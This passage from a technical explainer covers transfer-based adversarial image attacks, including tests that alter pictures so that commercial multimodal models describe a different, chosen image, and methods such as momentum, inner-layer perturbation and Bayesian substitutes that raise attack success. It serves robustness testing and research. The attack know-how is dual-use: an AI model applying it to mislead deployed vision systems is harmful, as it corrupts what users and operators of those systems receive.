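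More recent attacks can do this against commercial systems, but only at larger budgets. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take both images and text, altering one picture so that the model would describe a different, chosen picture. The model captioned both pictures, and a second model, GPT-4o, rated the similarity of the captions from 0 to 1. An attack succeeded if the rating was above 0.5.

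The table gives the average success rate on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, from 100 pairs of pictures.

| Budget | Average success |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

The success rate rises sevenfold from 4/255 to 8/255, roughly doubles from 8/255 to 16/255, and rises by a third from 16/255 to 32/255. Because the growth factor changes at every step, these four points give no sound basis for estimating success at 1/255.

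The 4.0% is 12 successes in 300 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 7%, but all three models were tested on the same 100 pairs, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Chance matches are unlikely to explain the successes, because four older attacks, tested on 100 pairs at 16/255, never succeeded on any of these three models.

The success rate depends on the similarity threshold as well as the budget. In a larger test with 1,000 pairs at 16/255, average success on the same three models was 57%. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised it to 85% for the same images. The test also doesn't count an altered image as a success if the model merely describes it wrongly, so the 4.0% success rate at 4/255 doesn't mean that the other 96% of descriptions were accurate.

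In these tests, average success at 16/255 rose from 29.0% with 50 iterations to 60.0% with 300 and 62.3% with 500. Su and colleagues' finding that altered images transfer better after fewer iterations therefore doesn't hold for every attack.

Raising the budget to improve transfer may also make an attack easier to detect. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* tested a detector on images from ten attacks. The average probability that the detector rated an altered image more suspicious than a clean one was 0.86 at 4/255 and 0.94 at both 8/255 and 16/255.

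### Controls for a test at 1/255

If few altered images fool the target at 1/255, small flaws in the test can produce more errors than the attack does. The easiest errors to remove are those the models already make on unaltered images. A tester can exclude them by using only images that both the substitute and the target classify correctly before the attack, though this may mean starting with many more images than the test needs.

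An image close to the target model's decision boundary can change label after almost any alteration, so the tester again needs random one-level noise as a control. Several random patterns per image give a steadier estimate than one. As a stricter control, the tester can add the perturbation that the attack computed for a different image, which keeps the adversarial structure but removes its connection to the picture. If these perturbations cause as many errors as those computed for the image itself, the target is sensitive to the type of pattern and not to the attack on that particular image.

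The tester should save every version of the image as an 8-bit PNG and reload it before giving it to either model, since rounding can erase fractional changes. The tester then has to check again that the altered image fools the substitute. Otherwise, a failure on the target could just mean that saving the image undid the attack.

An altered image must also be adjusted if the target model takes a different input size. Su and colleagues found that resizing altered images could significantly reduce transfer, so they cropped images that were too large for the target and added a white border to those that were too small. Cropping and borders can themselves cause errors, so the clean images and the random-noise copies need the same treatment. Using two models with the same input size avoids these adjustments, but the result is then weaker evidence about targets that resize their inputs.

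The following example uses invented results for 1,000 images that both models classify correctly.

| Version given to the target | Errors | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0% | Fixed by the selection |
| Random changes of one level | 8 | 0.8% | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| BIM at 1/255, computed on the substitute | 30 | 3.0% | 2.1% to 4.3% |

The attack caused 22 more errors than random noise, so the effect of its pattern is about 2.2 percentage points rather than 3.0. Both versions come from the same images, so the tester can also compare them image by image. Suppose that six images failed under both. Then 24 images failed only under the attack, and two failed only under the noise. If the attack were no better than noise, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 100,000 tests.

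Measuring a low transfer rate precisely takes a large sample. Ten errors in 1,000 images give a rate of 1.0% with a confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%, while 100 errors in 10,000 images narrow the interval to about 0.8% to 1.2%. If none of 100 images transfers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 1,000 images, that limit falls to about 0.3%.

A second run at 8/255, with the same models and images, checks that the test can detect transfer. If nothing transfers there either, the two models may be too different, or the tester may have made a mistake, such as giving the target model images with their colour channels in the wrong order. The report should state the number of images that fooled the substitute, the number that also fooled the target and the total number tested, so readers can work out both the transfer rate and the plain error rate.

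## Why transfer is weaker, and what strengthens it

A transferred attack follows one model's gradient but has to raise another model's loss, so it works only to the extent that the two gradients agree. The loss is nearly linear close to the original image, so a short calculation gives how much partial agreement weakens the attack there. The result shows how a model can pass a transfer test at 1/255 even though a white-box attack would succeed with a fraction of that budget.

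### Counting matching signs

Let s be the substitute's gradient and t the target model's. FGSM on the substitute changes pixel value i by ε·sign(s_i), so the target model's loss changes by

ε · [ t_1·sign(s_1) + t_2·sign(s_2) + … + t_n·sign(s_n) ]

Each term equals |t_i| if the two signs match and −|t_i| if they don't. A white-box attack would gain |t_i| from every value. If matches are equally common among large and small gradient entries, the transferred attack keeps a share of the white-box effect equal to the percentage of matching signs minus the percentage of mismatches. If 55% of the signs match, it keeps 55 − 45 = 10% of the effect.

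A transferred attack that keeps a tenth of its white-box effect needs ten times the budget. If a white-box attack changes an image's label at 0.2 levels, the transferred attack needs 2 levels, so a transfer test at 1/255 (one level) doesn't change the label. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of agreement.

| Matching signs | Share of white-box effect kept | Budget needed by transfer |
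|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | No budget is enough |
| 52% | 4% | 5 levels |
| 55% | 10% | 2 levels |
| 60% | 20% | 1 level |
| 75% | 50% | 0.4 levels |
| 100% | 100% | 0.2 levels |

On a 224 by 224 colour image, a white-box attack moves the score about 310 times as far as random noise does. A transferred attack with 10% of that effect still moves it about 31 times as far as the noise.

The assumption about gradient size matters because the same number of wrong signs can have very different effects. Suppose the target model has the three gradient entries from the FGSM example in the first section, +0.5, −2.0 and +0.1, and the substitute gets one of the three signs wrong. If the wrong sign is on the first entry, the attack keeps 1.6 of a possible 2.6, or 62%. If it is on the second, the total is −1.4 and the attack lowers the loss.

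### Gradient alignment

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the same kind of result for attacks with an L2 limit. For these attacks, the share of the effect that transfers equals the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients, which they call gradient alignment. They note that the definition changes slightly for other norms. Under an L∞ limit, only the signs of the substitute's gradient entries matter, but the sizes of the target's entries still count.

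The two measures are easy to connect if the gradient entries follow a joint normal distribution. The L∞ share then also equals the cosine, on average, and the signs match with probability

1/2 + arcsin(cosine)/π

When 55% of the signs match, the cosine is about 0.16. The attack keeps 16% of the effect instead of 10% because large entries are more likely to have matching signs than small ones. The image in the example would need about 1.3 levels instead of 2, so the attack would still fail at one level.

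Alignment is one of three factors in transfer that Demontis and colleagues identify. The second is the size of the target model's gradient, which limits what any attack can gain, however good the substitute. The third is how much the substitute's loss changes when it is retrained on a different sample of the same data. If the loss changes a lot, the attack may have found a maximum that exists only in that one training run. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, more strongly regularised models, whose loss varies less, typically make better substitutes.

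### Where the linear account fails

Gradient alignment between two models at the original image describes only the first step of an iterative attack. The attack computes its later gradients at perturbed images, where the two models' gradients may no longer align.

The account also predicts that transfer keeps the same share of the white-box effect at every budget, which can't hold at large budgets. In Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the median image on the undefended network needed about 25 times the white-box budget by transfer. If the loss were linear over that range, transfer would have kept 4% of the white-box effect. But the loss is unlikely to stay linear for 12.5 levels, so the 4% doesn't measure alignment within one level.

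Finally, an average share hides differences between images. With an average of 10%, some images may keep 30% and others may have a negative share. The images that transfer at 1/255 will mostly be those with unusually high agreement or a label that was already close to changing, so it is hard to estimate their number from the average.

### Do iterations overfit the substitute?

Kurakin and colleagues found that the attacks that best fooled their substitute network transferred worst to other networks, and tentatively suggested that iterative methods overfit to one network's parameters. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* generalizes this finding, stating that stronger attacks typically transfer less.

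The example with two pixel values from the section on step size shows how this could happen. Let the substitute's loss rise by δ1 + 0.44·δ2 − 0.8·δ1·δ2 and the target model's loss by δ1 + 0.44·δ2. The two gradients are then identical, and so perfectly aligned, at the original image.

| Attack computed on the substitute | Final change (δ1, δ2) | Gain on substitute | Gain on target model |
|---|---|---|---|
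| FGSM | (1, 1) | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| BIM, three one-level steps | (1, −1) | 1.36 | 0.56 |

BIM gains more than twice as much as FGSM on the substitute, but less than half as much as FGSM on the target model. This is because BIM corrects the second value to suit a curve in the loss that only the substitute has. The correction would have helped on the target too if its loss curved the same way, so whether iterations improve or harm transfer depends on whether the models share that curvature.

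In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran I-FGSM for 100 iterations on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks and compared the gradients of the two networks in each pair. After some initial iterations, the cosine similarity between the gradients fell as the attack went on.

They then replaced parts of the substitute's gradient computation with values from the target model. Using the target model's class probabilities helped most in the early iterations, and using its pattern of active neurons helped slightly more at the end. The probabilities help because the gradient depends on them, and the attack soon makes the substitute's prediction more wrong than the target model's. The next step then suits the target model less well, and the two predictions move further apart.

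In their Bayesian study, Li and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 at a budget of 8/255 and tested the images on ten other ImageNet networks. The average success rates were almost equal, at 27.1% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM. I-FGSM did better on seven networks, but FGSM did better on the three that were hardest to fool, Inception v3, PNASNet and SENet. On Inception v3, FGSM succeeded 21.5% of the time and I-FGSM 15.6%. The extra steps seem to have helped against networks that respond much like the ResNet-50 and hurt against the others.

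Transfer can also be weak without overfitting, when an attack's images lie only just past the substitute's decision boundary. Su and colleagues found that Carlini and Wagner's attack, which produces such images, transferred worse than I-FGSM. For better transfer, Demontis and colleagues recommend using the whole budget to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. An attacker at 1/255 should therefore continue past the first image that fools the substitute, although stopping there is fine in a white-box test.

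### Whether the gap closes at one level

In theory, single-step and iterative attacks should transfer more similarly at a smaller budget, because fewer gradient signs change along a shorter path. If no signs change, FGSM and BIM run for many steps produce the same image.

But a small difference between two perturbations can matter when the transferred effect is small. Suppose FGSM keeps 10% of the white-box effect on the target model, and an iterative attack reverses the sign of 5% of the changes, on values with typical gradients. The share kept would rise to 20% if every reversal increased the effect on the target model, and fall to zero if every reversal reduced it. More realistically, if 55% of the original signs were right among the reversed values, as among all values, the share would fall only to 9%.

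The gradient measurements by Li and colleagues offer indirect evidence about attacks at 1/255. Their steps were a hundredth of the budget. If they used a budget of 4/255, as they did elsewhere for CIFAR-10, each step was 0.04 levels, so no pixel value could move more than one level in the first 25 iterations. The image after 25 iterations would then be exactly what I-FGSM produces at a budget of 1/255 with the same step size and number of iterations. Their remedy, described below, improved alignment mainly after the first 20 iterations, by which point a pixel value could have moved at most 0.8 levels. This suggests that much of the divergence begins near or beyond the 1/255 limit, at least for two networks with the same architecture.

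The question can't be answered from measured success rates, because the tests at different budgets also used different datasets or networks. Testing FGSM and BIM on one pair of models at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 would answer it and require little compute.

### PGD's random start

A random start may help a white-box attack by leading to a better maximum. Transfer requires a maximum that is better on the target model, which a random start does not ensure.

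A random start can weaken transfer when the attack takes few steps. On a linear loss, one-step PGD with a random start gains a quarter less than FGSM, and this loss carries over to the target model. If FGSM keeps 10% of its white-box effect on the target, one-step PGD has 7.5% of FGSM's white-box effect there, and an image that needed 2 levels with FGSM needs about 2.7. With enough steps, most pixel values reach the edge of the ball anyway, and the random start affects only which maximum the attack finds.

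Demontis and colleagues list multiple starting points among the factors known to improve transfer. For nonlinear models, they start the attack once from the original and once from a randomly chosen example of the opposite class, moved to the nearest permitted point. At a budget of one level, this second start would already use the full budget wherever the two pictures differ, moving each value one level closer to the other picture. Evidence for this method doesn't carry over to PGD's random starts, which use uniform noise.

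Restarts also give the attack more attempts per image. If a tester sends the target model the results of five runs and counts a success when any of them fools it, the error rate will rise even if random starts are no better than starting from the original image. For a fair comparison, the random-noise control also needs five attempts per image.

### Momentum, transformations and inner layers

Most remedies are designed to keep the part of the gradient that other models share and discard the rest. The perturbation-decay paper by Li and colleagues compares several of them under equal conditions. Each attack ran for 100 steps of one level, on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a VGG-19 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the average success rate on 13 target models for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10.

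| Attack | Addition to I-FGSM | ImageNet, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | None | 22.4% | 48.6% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 28.6% | 50.5% |
| DI²-FGSM | Random input transformations | 46.9% | 53.5% |
| ILA++ | Direction in an inner layer | 47.0% | 58.9% |
| ILPD | Shrunken change in an inner layer | 57.1% | 62.8% |

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running total. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), the attacker moves each pixel value by the sign of m, where

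m = μ · (previous m) + g / ‖g‖₁

and μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. The idea is that the total smooths out steps that swing back and forth and carries the attack past weak local maxima.

Suppose one pixel value has scaled gradients of +3, +2, −1, +2 and −1 over five iterations, with a budget of one level and steps of 0.2 levels. I-FGSM takes three steps up and two down and ends 0.2 levels from the original, which rounds to no change in an 8-bit file. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 5, 4, 6 and 5, so momentum moves the value up every time and it ends a full level from the original. Some of momentum's advantage with a step size of ε/T may come from changing the pixels more, rather than in a better direction. The comparison in the table largely avoids this, because 100 one-level steps are more than enough for either attack to reach the edge of the budget.

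Momentum added 6.2 points at 8/255 and 1.9 points at 4/255. At 1/255 it could help only where gradient signs change during the attack, and a single-step momentum attack is the same as FGSM. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds an adaptive technique to several momentum attacks and reports higher average success than the originals.

Before computing each gradient, DI²-FGSM may randomly transform the input by resizing the image to a random size and padding it. The resulting gradients favor patterns that raise the loss across many versions of the image over patterns that work only at one exact alignment of pixels. The attack's success rate more than doubled on ImageNet but rose by only 4.9 points on CIFAR-10.

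Gains from transformations also vary between experiments. TI-FGSM, which favours perturbations that still work when the image shifts, added only 0.4 points to I-FGSM in this comparison but 6.3 points in the Bayesian study. Both experiments used a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-50 substitute, but the Bayesian study used 50 iterations and a different set of targets. Predicting the gain at 1/255 from either number would be a guess.

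Attacks on inner layers assume that different networks have similar early layers. ILA, which ILA++ builds on, first runs an ordinary attack and records how it changes the output of an inner layer. It then searches for an image that moves this output as far as possible in the recorded direction. Li and colleagues found that the result drifts from that direction, and that even a small drift, to a cosine similarity of about 0.90, weakened the attack on the target model.

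ILPD, their own method, avoids the second stage. If h is the first part of the substitute and γ is a number greater than 1, the rest of the network receives

h(x) + [ h(x + δ) − h(x) ] / γ

The attacker looks for the δ that maximises the loss even though the network receives only a fraction of the inner change. On ImageNet, γ = 10 gave the best result. Shrinking the change also makes the substitute's prediction less wrong during the attack, so the substitute's gradient stays closer to the target model's.

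ILPD was best in both settings, with a gain of 34.7 points on ImageNet at 8/255 and 14.2 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. All four remedies helped the attack less at the smaller budget. This doesn't establish a trend, because the image size and the substitute also differ, and none of the tests went down to 1/255. ILPD probably still has something to correct at that budget, because a white-box attack often fools an undefended network well before the perturbation reaches 1/255, and from then on the two models' predictions diverge.

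### Several substitutes, or a range of them

Averaging the gradients of several substitutes strengthens what they have in common and partly cancels what is peculiar to each. If any two models, including the target, have gradients with a cosine of c, then under the normal assumption the average over M equally weighted substitutes has a cosine with the target model's gradient of

c·√M / √(1 + (M − 1)·c)

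The table applies this to c = 0.1 and to an image that a white-box attack fools at 0.2 levels.

| Substitutes | Share of white-box effect kept | Budget needed by transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.0 levels |
| 4 | 17.5% | 1.1 levels |
| 10 | 23% | 0.9 levels |
| Unlimited | 32% | 0.6 levels |

In this example, ten substitutes would be enough to fool the target model within one level, and four would just miss. Real substitutes are often more similar to one another than to the target, so each extra one helps less.

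In tests by Li and colleagues at a budget of 8/255, adversarial examples made on an ensemble of four ImageNet networks fooled seven other networks 46.6% of the time on average, compared with 26.8% for I-FGSM examples made on a single ResNet-50.

Their own method replaces the network's fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights, as in Bayesian statistics, and draws new weights from it at each iteration. A perturbation can then succeed only if it works across the whole range of networks this produces. Before the attack, they also fine-tune the network so that it stays accurate when its weights change slightly.

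| Substitute | FGSM, CIFAR-10, 4/255 | I-FGSM, CIFAR-10, 4/255 | FGSM, ImageNet, 8/255 | I-FGSM, ImageNet, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.5% | 43.1% | 27.1% | 27.7% |
| Bayesian, fine-tuned | 50.7% | 83.4% | 62.4% | 91.3% |

This is the best evidence for the overfitting explanation. On ImageNet, iterating added less than one point with the ordinary substitute and 29 points with the Bayesian one. Extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to whatever supplies the gradients, which helps transfer when the gradients come from a range of networks rather than a single one. Fine-tuning accounts for much but not all of the gain. On CIFAR-10, random weights without fine-tuning raised I-FGSM's success from 43.1% to 57.4%.

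Li and colleagues also tested the method on ImageNet at 4/255, where it fooled five networks between 61% and 97% of the time. This is the strongest result here at a small budget, and a good reason to include such a substitute in a test at 1/255, where its gain is still unmeasured. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 8/255, however, the method succeeded only 11.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for plain I-FGSM.

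### Adversarially trained substitutes

Awad and colleagues tested whether adversarially trained networks make better substitutes. They used four small architectures as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The tests used 2,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 16/255. Their attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged over copies of the image that range from nearly black to full brightness. The table gives the target models' average accuracy, so a lower figure means better transfer.

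| Substitute | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained substitutes worked better against both groups, by 6 points for ordinary targets and 35 for adversarially trained ones. Awad and colleagues also infer a shared vulnerability because 13.2% is lower than 26.6%. That comparison is weaker evidence, because adversarially trained networks make more mistakes even on clean images. The 35-point difference is better evidence because the targets are the same in both rows.

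Their explanation is that adversarial training makes networks rely on features that other networks are more likely to share, such as an animal's head and legs, while ordinary networks rely more on texture and background. This is plausible but not well tested, because the evidence is a set of maps showing which pixels influenced the predictions, with an ostrich as the main example.

Dong and colleagues' median budgets are consistent with this. Between two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the transferred attack needed a little less than twice the white-box budget. On the linear account, it therefore kept over half of the white-box effect, but it kept only about 4% when transferred from an adversarially trained network to an ordinary one.

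There is little reason to expect the advantage of an adversarially trained substitute to carry over to 1/255. Even a white-box attack at this budget leaves most of an adversarially trained target's correct predictions unchanged. The advantage against an ordinary target was modest even at 16/255, and the features that adversarially trained networks use are by design hard to alter with small changes. It is also difficult to check images in advance on such a substitute, because few changes of 1/255 fool it.

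### Similar architectures and training data

Transfer is often stronger when the substitute comes from the same family as the target. In Su and colleagues' tests at budgets of about 26 to 77 levels, I-FGSM images transferred almost perfectly between ResNets of different depths, and within the DenseNet and VGG families. Awad and colleagues saw strong transfer from small to large versions of DenseNet, EfficientNet and ViT, even with ordinary training.

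At 8/255, architecture family predicted transfer less reliably. The perturbation-decay paper's I-FGSM images from a ResNet-50 fooled a different ResNet-50 38.2% of the time and a ResNet-152 only 18.9%, but a DenseNet-121 49.2%. Differences in training may explain this, since the researchers used networks that other people had trained. Larger differences in design still reduced transfer, as the same images fooled each of four vision transformers only 3.8% to 5.2% of the time.

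The attacker doesn't need the target model's own training images. Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 digits for the target model and 5,900 different ones for the substitute. They never queried the target, and attacks still transferred. Both sets came from the same source, so an attacker with pictures from another camera or hospital might do worse.

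### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

Suppose the true class leads its nearest rival by 1 and the attacker's chosen class by 6 on the target model. A transferred perturbation that can narrow either lead by 2 can change the label, but not to the chosen class. The nearest rival may also differ between the source and target models, but this doesn't hurt an untargeted attack.

A targeted attacker also has to use an iterative method, which risks overfitting. Su and colleagues found that targeted FGSM succeeded less than 3% of the time even on the network that supplied the gradient, and that larger budgets lowered its success rate further. I-FGSM did well on that network with only ten iterations.

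Targeted attacks transferred much less often than untargeted ones, even though Su and colleagues measured them more leniently. They counted a targeted attack as a success if the chosen class was among the target model's five most probable classes, while an untargeted attack had to change the top label.
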